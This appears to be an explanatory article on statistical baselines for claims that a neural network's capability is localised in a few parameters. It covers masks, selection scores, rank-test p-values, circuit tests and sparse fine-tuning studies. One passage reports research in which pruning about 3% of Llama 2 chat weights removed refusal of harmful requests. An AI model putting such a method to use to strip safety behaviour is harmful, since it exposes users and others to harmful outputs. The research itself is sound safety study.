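# Random-subset baselines for claims that a capability is localised in few parameters

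## What does it mean to say that a capability is stored in a few parameters?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. Many papers report that one ability of a network, such as doing arithmetic, recalling a single fact or refusing harmful requests, depends on a small fraction of these parameters. Researchers call such a finding localisation. They usually support it by training, altering or deleting the chosen parameters and observing the expected change in what the network does. A random-subset baseline repeats the same experiment on an equal number of parameters drawn at random. If the result is the same, the experiment is not evidence that the chosen parameters are special.

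Localisation claims would have practical uses if they were true. Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, pointed out that each fine-tuned copy of the language model BERT takes up about 500 megabytes, and that thousands of such copies exist. If training changed only a few weights, users could store and send the changes alone. If developers knew which weights held a given fact or behaviour, they could correct an outdated fact without retraining, delete dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest of the model, or protect the model's refusal of harmful requests from later tampering.

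### Parameters and the parts they form

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. A typical layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a block of neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, weighted by its own row of parameters, and passes the sum through a simple function. The layer then adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, which is the input to the next layer.

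Papers localise capabilities to units of different sizes, and those sizes are easy to misjudge. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studies a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. Each head has more than half a million weights in its output matrix alone. Papers also differ in their terms. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" for a single entry of a weight matrix, which most other work calls a weight.

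A percentage also doesn't show how many parameters are involved. The Hugging Face model card for *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from Moonshot, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. One per cent of that is 28 billion, four times as many as in the whole model that Wang and Veitch used.

### Masks and masked updates

To restrict an experiment to a subset, researchers use a mask *m*, a list with one entry per parameter: one if the parameter belongs to the subset, zero if it does not. The masked update is

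new weights = old weights + *m* ⊙ change

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Take four weights (0.8, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1), a proposed change (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2, −0.4) and the mask (0, 1, 0, 1). The new weights are (0.8, 0.1, 0.5, −0.3): the first and third have not moved. In ordinary training the change is minus the step size times the gradient, the list of slopes that tells how the training loss responds to each weight. With that substitution the formula becomes the update rule in *GEM* (2025), a paper on sparse fine-tuning.

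In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained models using random masks. They randomly selected the same fraction of entries from every weight matrix and fixed this mask before training. At each step, they computed the gradient for all parameters and multiplied it by the mask, so every parameter outside the mask kept its original value.

### How researchers choose the subset

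A selection method gives every parameter a score and keeps the highest. Five scores recur.

**Weight magnitude** is simply |*w*|. It needs no data and takes no account of the task.

**Gradient size**, |∂*L*/∂*w*|, measures how steeply the task loss *L* changes as the weight *w* changes. SIFT, one method that uses this score, computes it on the first batch of training data and then updates only the top-scoring weights. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that SIFT's developers noticed that random masks also gave non-trivial performance.

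**Fisher information** measures how sensitive the model's output is to a weight. For one weight it is

*F* = average of (∂ log *p*(*y*|*x*) / ∂*w*)²

over inputs *x* and outputs *y* drawn from the model's own distribution *p*. If someone nudges the weight by a small amount δ, the output distribution shifts by an amount proportional to *F*δ². Sung and colleagues built their mask, which they named FISH, from the *k* parameters with the largest *F*. Many implementations put the correct answer from the training data in place of the sampled *y*, and *F* then becomes the average squared gradient of the loss. It still differs from gradient size, because squaring comes before averaging: two examples that pull a weight in opposite directions cancel in the average gradient and add up in the Fisher score.

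A weight's Fisher score, *F*, is related to its gradient. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) proves that a weight's expected gradient is at most a constant times √*F*, where the constant depends on the training signal. A weight with a tiny *F* therefore has a small expected gradient, though a weight with a large *F* need not have a large one. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of weights by Fisher score contained 47.4% of the top 1% by gradient, whereas a random 1% of weights would contain about 1%.

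**SNIP** scores each weight by |*w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*|, the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) derived the score in *SNIP* by attaching to each connection a switch *c*, equal to one when the connection is on and zero when it is off. Measuring the loss with each switch off in turn would take a separate pass through the data for every connection, so they used the slope of the loss with respect to *c* at *c* = 1, which one forward and backward pass gives for all connections. By the chain rule, that slope is *w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*. The score is therefore a linear estimate of how much deleting the weight would change the loss. Lee and colleagues designed it for untrained networks, and Wei and colleagues later applied it to trained language models.

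**Wanda** scores a weight by multiplying its magnitude by the norm of its input over a sample of text, |*w*| · ‖*x*‖. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) motivates this score with a neuron that has two inputs. Suppose the weights are 0.1 and 1, and the inputs typically have size 20 and 0.5. The second weight has the larger magnitude, but Wanda gives it a score of 0.5 and the first weight a score of 2. This matters because a few inputs in large language models are about 100 times larger than the rest.

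The chosen subset also depends on which weights are ranked against each other. Zhang and colleagues ranked all the model's weights together, whereas Sun and colleagues ranked each weight only against the others feeding the same output, and so removed the same share of weights from every output. The same score can therefore produce quite different subsets, and a random comparison subset has to follow the same grouping rule.

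None of the five scores measures storage. Gradient size and Fisher information estimate where a small change would have a large effect, which is reasonable to want to know before training. SNIP and Wanda estimate how much removing a parameter would harm the model. Magnitude is popular mostly because it is quick to compute. *MechSparse* (2026) compares selection methods at equal budget, and there magnitude took about 11 seconds to compute and a score based on activations took 19, while the Fisher score needed a short training pass.

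### Storage claims and control claims

"The capability is in these parameters" can be a claim about storage or about control. The storage claim is that one particular subset holds the behaviour and other subsets do not hold it equally. The weaker control claim is that changing the subset is enough to change the behaviour. Papers often establish the control claim but word their conclusion as a storage claim.

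In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) located facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with causal tracing. This method scrambles the subject of a sentence and tests which internal representations, once restored, bring back the right answer. They then edited the facts at various layers and found that where tracing had placed a fact explained almost none of the variation in whether the edit worked. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, though only some happen to, and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have contributed to the residual stream.

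*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) also notes that correct localisation does not by itself guarantee control. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) studied 3,000 records from nine datasets and found that static evidence about location added little to forecasts of an intervention's effect. The effect of a small trial intervention was a much better predictor of the effect of a larger one.

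Claims that a capability is stored in individual weights may not be strictly true of any model. A model appears to represent many more features than its vectors have dimensions, so features share directions and overlap slightly, which is known as superposition. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, argue that this is why sorting weights by task cannot fully separate one ability from another. They had previously advocated fine-tuning only the task-relevant neurons to preserve a model's general skills, and they now consider that approach a partial remedy. A realistic storage claim is therefore that a behaviour depends much more on one subset of weights than on others of the same size.

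### Four experiments under one name

*Training only the subset*, or sparse fine-tuning, starts with a model that performs a task badly and updates only the masked parameters until it performs the task well. Sung and colleagues matched ordinary training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while updating 0.5% of a 330-million-parameter BERT. This supports a control claim, but could hardly support a storage claim about the original model, since the training put the improvement in those parameters.

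*Editing* replaces one behaviour with another, such as making a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The experimenter looks for a change at the chosen location that produces the new behaviour. Success again supports a control claim. Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find at 16 attention heads that a standard method had linked to truthfulness, and the model became about as truthful as full fine-tuning could make it. The best edits they found at 16 random heads often worked just as well.

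*Erasing knowledge through the subset*, or localised unlearning, updates only the subset's parameters to lower the probability of the right answer. Because the method searches for new weight values, it may find ones that suppress an answer the model holds elsewhere rather than remove it. Success on its own therefore supports a control claim. It could bear on storage if the experimenter already knew from independent evidence where the knowledge was, and if erasure through those parameters worked better than erasure through others.

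*Removing the subset*, or ablation, sets the chosen parameters to zero and measures what the model loses. Wei and colleagues removed about 3% of the weights of Llama 2 chat models, choosing weights that scored high in importance for refusing harmful requests and low for general tasks. The share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse rose from zero to over 90%, while accuracy on general tasks fell only mildly. Of the four experiments, only this one can support a claim that the capability is stored in the subset, and only if removing other subsets of the same size does not cause similar damage.

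### Why success on a chosen subset can mean little

A hypothetical network of 1,000 weights answers 20% of a set of arithmetic questions. A selection method picks ten weights, and training only those ten raises the score to 70%. To test whether those ten are special, a researcher can divide the other 990 into 99 groups of ten and train each group alone, starting from the original network every time. If every group also reaches 70%, the method would have got the same score by picking any of them, so its result shows that training ten weights is enough but gives no reason to think arithmetic is stored in the ten it picked.

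Adewuyi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 20 different random masks, each selecting 1% of the weights (about 15 million) to update. Nearly all of the runs equalled or beat training the whole model, although any two masks shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights. In supervised fine-tuning, *SliceFine* (2025) reports strong accuracy from updating a random 10% of each weight matrix, but the mask could be redrawn during training, so the updates may have reached far more than 10% of the weights.

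Random subsets do not always perform as well as chosen ones, so the two have to be compared by experiment. When Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, their Fisher-chosen masks clearly beat random masks of equal size. *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found that choosing weights by gradient size was consistently better than choosing them at random. Even a clear win shows only that the chosen weights are easier to train. Zhang and colleagues caution that the sparse subset that supports learning "need not be unique".

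Removal involves no such retraining. If we set ten weights of the imaginary network to zero, no optimiser then adjusts the other weights to make up for the loss or rebuild the behaviour elsewhere. The natural null result is therefore that removing a small random subset will usually make little difference, because large models have a lot of redundancy, even though training a random subset may well succeed. Sun and colleagues deleted half of the weights in the linear layers of a 65-billion-parameter model, and its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 66.97% to 66.67%. They chose the lowest-scoring weights, and deleting the smallest weights instead lowered accuracy by about four points, so the result does not carry over to random deletion at that scale. It does make heavy damage from losing a random 1% seem unlikely.

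A chosen 1% whose removal destroys one skill and spares the others stands out against that background. The other skills have to survive because high-scoring weights often include some that the whole model depends on, such as those attached to the few very large inputs, and deleting them would ruin arithmetic along with everything else. Wei and colleagues excluded weights important for general tasks from their safety set for this reason. Even a selective loss shows only that the model needs the subset for the skill, not that the skill is stored there, because the model also needs weights that only pass a signal between two other parts.

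## How is a random-subset baseline built, and how is its result read?

There are nearly always too many parameter subsets of a given size to test them all, so researchers build a random-subset baseline by testing a random sample and seeing where the chosen subset ranks against it.

### The rank test

The test has four steps:

1. Fix the chosen subset and the score, such as accuracy after training the subset or accuracy lost after removing it.
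2. Draw *B* random subsets of the same size.
3. Run the identical experiment on each one.
4. Count the random subsets that do at least as well as the chosen one, and call that number *r*.

The p-value is

*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*B* + 1)

If the selection method were no better than a random draw, the chosen subset's score would be equally likely to rank anywhere from first to last among the *B* + 1 scores. The formula gives the probability, under this assumption, of ranking at least as high as the chosen subset did. If the chosen subset beats every random one, *r* = 0 and this probability is 1/(*B* + 1).

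Computing *r*/*B* instead produces too many false alarms. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake in much of the genetics literature. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, *r*/*B* accepts any subset that at most one random subset matches. This happens by chance 2 times in 21, so the false alarm rate is 9.5% instead of 5%. The ratio can also be exactly zero, and it then stays zero under any correction for multiple tests. In their example, 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes would produce about 30 zeros even if no gene had any effect. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the conditions under which the corrected formula is exact, including that no draw repeats the original. Drawing with repeats makes the formula slightly too cautious, which hardly matters when the number of possible subsets is large.

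The number of random subsets limits how small *p* can be. With three, *p* cannot be lower than 1/4, or 0.25, even if the chosen subset beats them all by a wide margin. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19, and with 19 the chosen subset must beat every one. The 20 random masks that Adewuyi and colleagues trained would be just enough to test a chosen mask at the 0.05 level, since the smallest possible *p* would be 1/21, or 0.048.

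Testing several claims at once requires more draws. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model of computer code. For each of 16 elements of the Python language, such as the "for" loop, Wilam set the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to it to zero, and compared the damage with that from zeroing 320 random sets of the same size. With 16 tests, the standard corrections require the smallest p-value to be no higher than 0.05/16, or about 0.0031, which is possible only with at least 319 draws. At the end of pretraining, eight of the 16 sets did more damage than every random set, and all eight results remained significant after correction.

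### A worked example from particle physics

Particle collisions produce jets, narrow sprays of particles, and physicists want to know what kind of particle started each one. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer with 16 attention heads to distinguish jets started by top quarks from other jets. They switched off each head in turn and picked the six whose removal reduced the model's performance most. Then they kept those six on and switched off the other ten.

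Rai and Ganguly scored the result by AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The full model scored 0.979, and the six chosen heads alone scored 0.953. They repeated the experiment with 200 random sets of six heads, whose mean AUC was 0.869. Eight of the 200 sets scored at least 0.953, so *r* is 8 and *p* is 9/201, or about 0.045.

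This is fair but borderline evidence that the six heads do better than a typical set of six. Two more random sets doing at least as well would have raised *p* to 0.055, and *r* would vary by about three from one sample of 200 to the next.

As Rai and Ganguly make clear, the result doesn't show that only these six heads could perform the task. There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads out of 16. If about 4% of them do as well, as in the sample, about 320 other sets could equally be called "the circuit". Testing all 8,008 would take 40 times as much computation as the random sample and give the exact rank of the original six.

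The result also provides little evidence about five of the six heads. The most important head reaches an AUC of about 0.87 on its own, which is roughly the mean for the random six-head sets. A random set of six has a three-in-eight chance of including that head, and much of the difference between good and bad random sets may depend on whether they include it. A more informative baseline would keep that head in every set and draw the other five at random.

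The test uses ranks because a rank is unaffected by how extreme the outlying random scores are. The chosen circuit is only 0.67 standard deviations above the random mean, which would give a *p* of about 0.25 if the random scores followed a bell curve. They don't, since several sets scored above 0.93 and others fell below 0.65, so Rai and Ganguly declined to quote a p-value based on standard deviations. Wilam had a related problem with removal. A few random sets included neurons that the whole model depends on, and the standard deviation kept growing as the number of draws rose.

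### Formal tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed a fuller set of tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They define a circuit as a set of connections between a model's attention heads and neuron blocks that is supposed to carry out one task. Their three criteria are that the circuit alone should do the task as well as the whole model (mechanism preservation), that removing it should leave the model unable to do the task (mechanism localisation), and that it should contain no unnecessary connections (minimality).

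Each criterion has a strict test. For preservation, the circuit should outscore the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs. For localisation, the model's scores with the circuit removed should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. For minimality, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, deleted one of the new connections and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times to build a reference distribution for connections that presumably do nothing. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if deleting it changes the score by an amount that is clearly not larger than 90% of the changes in that distribution.

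They also ran looser tests against random circuits. They built each circuit by adding random walks from the model's input to its output until it had enough connections. They drew 100 of these and compared them with the candidate on how closely each circuit alone reproduces the full model's scores and how much damage removing it does.

They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. A compiler had written two of them into the model, so the right answer was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. The indirect-object circuit identifies who received something in a sentence about two people. The greater-than circuit completes a date range with a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

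| Circuit | Does the task as well as the model | Removal takes away the ability | No unnecessary connections | Removal hurts more than removing random connections outside the circuit | Removal hurts more than removing random connections from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass | not reported | not reported |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
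| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear | pass | fail |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. Shi and colleagues list it as passing the minimality test in their main results, but they write in an appendix that fewer than half of its connections stand out from the reference distribution.

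The looser tests use a binomial test, which supports a different claim from the rank test. The rank test only rules out that the chosen subset is an ordinary random draw, whereas Shi and colleagues wanted to show that a candidate beats at least 90% of random circuits. A candidate whose true share of wins was exactly 90% would win 95 or more of 100 comparisons 5.8% of the time, and 96 or more 2.4% of the time, so passing at the usual threshold of 0.05 takes 96 wins. In the jet classifier, the six chosen heads won 192 of 200 comparisons, which is strong evidence that they beat 90% of six-head sets (*p* about 0.001) but almost no evidence that they beat 95% (*p* about 0.33).

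Beating random circuits turned out to be a weak test, because a circuit can rank far above them and still include many parts that don't matter. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three strict tests, yet they reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, with little or no loss.

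The choice of which connections to sample from also changed one result. Removing the docstring circuit did more damage than removing random connections from outside it, but not more than removing random connections from the whole model, some of which belong to the circuit. Sampling only from outside the chosen subset makes the test easier to pass, so a paper should say which pool it used.

Results also depended on the method of removal. When Shi and colleagues replaced the removed signals with signals from a slightly altered prompt, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the indirect-object or greater-than circuit. This did not happen when they set the signals to zero. They concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

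### Which subsets to draw

The simplest baseline draws parameters or components uniformly at random, so each is equally likely to be chosen. Selection methods, however, tend to favour certain layers, certain kinds of weight matrix, or large weights. If damaging any weights in those places hurts the model more than damaging weights elsewhere, the chosen subset will beat uniform draws even if the selection score has found nothing specific to the task. A random subset matched to the chosen one on the favoured property rules out that explanation.

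The random subset takes the same number of components from each layer as the chosen one. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for attention heads that respond to how often each of two symbols appears in a prompt. When they switched off eight of these heads in a 410-million-parameter model, its accuracy at judging which of two statements had more supporting reports fell by 8.2 percentage points. Switching off random heads with the same spread over layers lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

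Layer matching would be informative for the jet classifier, where two of the six chosen heads are in the first layer, three in the second and one in the fourth. Each layer has four heads, so only 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 sets have that spread, including the chosen one. Running the other 95 would take less compute than the 200 uniform draws did, and would show whether the particular heads matter or mainly their depth.

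A **module** is a type of weight matrix, such as those that produce an attention head's queries or its output. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that stay highly active across many tasks, counting each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. Switching off 90 such neurons, out of roughly 1.2 million in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reduced accuracy on four benchmarks to zero. The intact model scored 0.713 on one of them, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. Switching off 90 random neurons within a single module left the MMLU score between 0.702 and 0.718, depending on the module.

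**Weight size.** Ji and colleagues also switched off neurons with large weights as a control. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this cut accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 0.748 to 0.108, whereas switching off uniformly random neurons cut it only to 0.688. Switching off large-weight neurons is therefore enough to cause most of the drop in accuracy on that benchmark, and a uniform baseline would not have shown this. Switching off the chosen neurons still did more damage. It reduced every benchmark score to zero and ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text, which switching off the large-weight neurons barely affected.

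**Activation.** Neurons that fire strongly on all inputs may matter for all tasks. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares the effects of switching off three sets of 28 neurons. Switching off neurons with a much greater impact on the target task than on random text lowered performance by 17.8%. Switching off neurons with a high average impact, or one random neuron from each layer, made almost no difference. The drop therefore depended on how specific the neurons were to the task rather than on their general activity.

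Controls can be less closely matched than a paper's description suggests. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, extracted features from networks trained to solve physics equations and compared each chosen feature with the ten closest to it in average activation and in the length of its direction vector. But their training method fixes every such vector at length one, so only the activation match has any effect. Taking the ten nearest features also isn't a random draw, and even if it were, ten controls could not bring *p* below 1/11, or about 0.09.

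Controls can also match content, by taking parts that serve a different skill, which matters most in removal experiments.

When components are ranked by a score, the chosen set can be compared with two more sets. The first is the next-ranked set, which contains the components just below the cut-off. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) includes an experiment that ranks neurons by how closely their activity tracks location, then silences successive blocks of eight, one block at a time. If the second block matters as much as the first, the score may still be informative, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and a claim that the skill sits in exactly the first eight neurons fails. The second is the lowest-ranked set, which tests the score itself. If training the bottom 1% of weights works as well as training the top 1%, the ranking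 has no bearing on the outcome. The lowest-ranked set should not replace random draws, though, because its members may be nearly inactive and therefore easy to outperform.

Increasing the size of the random sets gives a sense of scale that a p-value doesn't. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ji and colleagues had to switch off about 144,000 random neurons, roughly 1,600 times the number in their selected set, before scores on all four benchmarks fell to zero.

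### Selection, tuning and seeds

A subset should be tested on data that was not used to choose it. Selection methods search through many candidates, and the winner scores highest partly because it is better and partly because of luck on the selection data. If 20 subsets each had a true accuracy of 70% and were each scored on a separate sample of 200 questions, the best would score about six points above its true accuracy. That advantage would disappear on new questions. Random subsets have no such advantage, so a comparison on the selection data favours the chosen subset.

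Rai and Ganguly picked their heads and measured their circuit on jets from the same test set. With thousands of jets and only 16 heads to rank, the resulting bias is probably small, but *p* is 0.045, so even a small bias could have brought it below 0.05. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) follows a stricter procedure. It selects 12 candidate neurons using one prompt per question, then keeps the list fixed and uses rephrased prompts and other questions only for testing. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so all of them can be measured without sampling. This gives exact ranks among subsets of the candidates, but not against subsets from the rest of the model.

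Li and colleagues used separate batches for selection and testing, but three of their four ways of ordering the symbols allow only one prompt for each count, so both batches contained the same prompts. For the fourth ordering they ran a harder test, repeating the whole selection procedure 99 times on prompts with reshuffled labels so that the chance results also came from a search. This gave *p* = 0.01, the lowest value that 99 repetitions allow. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes checking the search in another way, by running the same method on a network with randomised weights. If the method finds an equally convincing subset there, the original finding does not depend on what the model learned.

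In experiments that train the subset, the learning rate also needs to be tuned separately for each arm. A rate that suits a full update may be too low for an update to 1% of the weights, and the best rate for a chosen subset may not be the best for a random one. The choice of rate can therefore decide which arm performs better. Ji and colleagues trained both the full model and their chosen neurons at a single learning rate, 0.00002, so their comparison holds at that rate and may not hold at others. A fair comparison tries the same range of rates on the chosen and random arms and picks the best for each on validation data. Tuning every random draw separately would take a lot of compute, so a reasonable compromise is to tune on a few extra random subsets and use the resulting rate for all the random draws in the comparison.

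Removal studies can use hundreds of random draws, while training studies often have three, probably because each draw takes far less compute in a removal study. Shi and colleagues report that their software evaluates hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics card. A training study needs a whole training run for each draw.

Scores vary between random draws and, separately, between training seeds, the random numbers that set a network's starting weights and the order of its data. Rai and Ganguly trained five full models from different seeds, and their AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.0005. Across random head sets within one model, the standard deviation was 0.125, 250 times as large. A small error bar from one random mask trained with five seeds reflects only the variation between seeds. With only one random subset, *B* is 1 and *p* cannot fall below 0.5. It would be better to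 use the five runs on different random subsets. If the chosen subset's score is an average over several seeds, each random subset's score should be too, because averaging reduces noise and makes an extreme score by chance less likely.

### When the difference is not significant

The chosen subset can have a high p-value even if it works better than most random subsets. With ten random draws, a chosen subset that beats eight has a p-value of 3/11, or about 0.27, but it may well be better than 80% of all possible subsets.

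A circuit passes the strict tests for preservation and localisation when they don't detect a problem, so a small dataset makes passing easier. The induction circuit passed the localisation test with *p* = 0.67 on a dataset of 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real difference.

To claim that random subsets do just as well, a researcher has to choose in advance the largest gap that would count as no difference, then show that the plausible range for the true gap lies within that margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point, and a chosen mask scores 0.4 points above the mean of 20 random masks whose scores have a standard deviation of two points. The 95% range for the gap is about −0.5 to 1.3 points, even before counting the noise in the chosen mask's own score. This range includes both zero and gaps larger than the margin,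 so the result doesn't settle whether random subsets do just as well. About 50 more random masks would narrow the range enough to settle it, if the gap stayed at 0.4 points.

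## Do chosen parameters beat random ones in sparse supervised fine-tuning?

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples that come with the right answers. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) asked where in the model a skill learned this way is stored. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on 13 classification tasks. Given enough training data, fewer than 8,500 of the changed weights recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Random sets of that size did far worse. Random sets did very well in several later studies, but most of those studies used a different experiment.

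### Transplanting weights after training

Panigrahi and colleagues started with two copies of the model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after it. They used a mask *m* to build a third:

grafted weights = original weights + *m* ⊙ (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

They called this grafting and did no further training after it. To find the mask, they started with the 0.001% of weights that had changed most in fine-tuning. They then gave every weight a number between zero and one and ran 100 steps of gradient descent on those numbers, using the task's loss and keeping the weights fixed. On SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, the graft scored 92.4% and the fully fine-tuned model 92.3%. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the scores were 84.7% and 88.0%. Choosing the weights that had changed most, without the search,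 worked much less well when the mask was small.

Grafting is a stricter test of the chosen weights than sparse fine-tuning. An optimiser that trains only a subset can find values that work while everything else stays fixed. Grafted values come from a run in which all the other weights were changing too, and they have to work without those changes. Biases, the constants added to each neuron's input, show the difference. BitFit, which trains only the biases (about 0.1% of the model), reached 87.8% on QNLI, almost the same as full fine-tuning. But when Panigrahi and colleagues copied only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model into the original, most of the skill did not transfer. A model can learn the task through its biases alone, but ordinary fine-tuning had put the skill mostly in other parameters. A graft can therefore be evidence about where one training run put a skill, which sparse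 fine-tuning can't be.

The random baseline for grafting is weak, though. A random 0.01% of weights carries, on average, 0.01% of the total squared change, so the grafted model is almost identical to the original and would fail even if the skill were spread evenly over the network. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Le Yu and others that one can discard a random 99% of the changes made by fine-tuning with little loss. Yu's group scaled up the remaining changes to compensate, which a graft does not do. Their method is unlikely to work when only 0.01% of the changes are kept, but the finding suggests that small random grafts fail partly because they change so little.

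The mask search may also be learning part of the task. There are more than 2^100,000 possible masks of this size, and gradient descent chose among them using the task's labels. A useful control would be to shuffle the fine-tuning changes among the weights and run the same search. If that search found an equally good graft, we could infer little about the original training run from the chosen locations.

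A comparison between tasks is more convincing. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and learned a separate mask for each. Every graft recovered between 82% and 97% of the full model's improvement on its own task. Each also helped a few closely related tasks, but most others improved much less, and performance on some fell below the original model's.

How well grafting works also depends on the optimiser. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained on a single task with AdamW, which is more common for language models, they found no small graft that performed well. Small grafts worked once they added a penalty on the total distance the weights moved, which favours changing few weights. The model they trained on eight tasks with AdamW needed no penalty. So how concentrated a skill is depends at least partly on how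 the model is trained.

### Training random weights from the start

Panigrahi and colleagues also trained only the weights in the learned mask, starting from the original model. This gave 87.4% on QNLI, better than the graft, which they took as a sign that the mask picks out a meaningful sub-network. That interpretation holds only if training the weights in random masks of the same size works less well.

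Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, found that fine-tuning works well even when a random mask leaves very few parameters trainable. They tested three OPT models on 11 language tasks, with 1,000 training examples per task. Before training, they chose the trainable parameters at random from the matrices that produce the queries and values in the attention layers. They compared the results with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The table gives average scores over the 11 tasks.

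| Model size | All weights | LoRA | Random 0.1% | Random 0.01% | Random 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 62.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 57.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 70.2 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| 13 billion | 75.8 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 75.2 |

Xu and Zhang note that larger models tolerate sparser masks. The number of trained weights seems to explain this better than the percentage. Models lost between two and four points when about 13,000 random weights were trained (0.01% of the smallest model or 0.001% of the middle one). They lost less than one point or none when about 130,000 were trained (0.01% of the middle model or 0.001% of the largest).

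These results depend on the learning rate. Small masks need much higher learning rates, because a few weights have to move further to change the output by the same amount. On SST-2 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the best rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.05 for a random 0.001% mask, 50,000 times as large. Xu and Zhang point out that earlier research usually treated random masks as a poor baseline. Random masks do perform poorly at the learning rates that suit other methods.

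Very small masks fell short of full fine-tuning when there was more training data. With all 27,300 training examples of MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 81.2% when Xu and Zhang trained every weight, 80.1% when they trained a random 0.1% and 72.2% when they trained a random 0.001%. Tiny masks may therefore have done well in the main experiment partly because there were only 1,000 examples to fit.

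Rios and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma and Mistral models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained random subsets of between 5% and about 0.04% of the weights, plus the whole classification head, the small final layer that turns the model's output into a label. On IMDB film reviews, the 7-billion-parameter base model reached 97.4% with full fine-tuning, 97.3% with a random 0.05% of weights and 97.1% with LoRA. Training the head alone gave 94.9%, so no mask could add much on this task. Some of the GLUE tasks are more informative. On QNLI, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 47.3% when only the head was trained, 79.8% with a random 0.037% of weights and 81.2% with full fine-tuning. However, a random 0.5% gave just 72.9%, and there is no obvious reason for more weights to do worse. Differences of a few points probably reflect training noise or tuning as much as the mask.

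Both studies mainly compare against full fine-tuning and LoRA, so they don't test whether chosen masks beat random ones. They do show that there is often little left for selection to improve.

### Random masks against selection methods

Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, compared chosen and random subsets directly and tuned the learning rate separately for each method and task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SST-2, QNLI, and tests of recognising names in text and classifying questions, with five runs for each combination of method and task. Each subset was about as large as the set of biases that BitFit trains.

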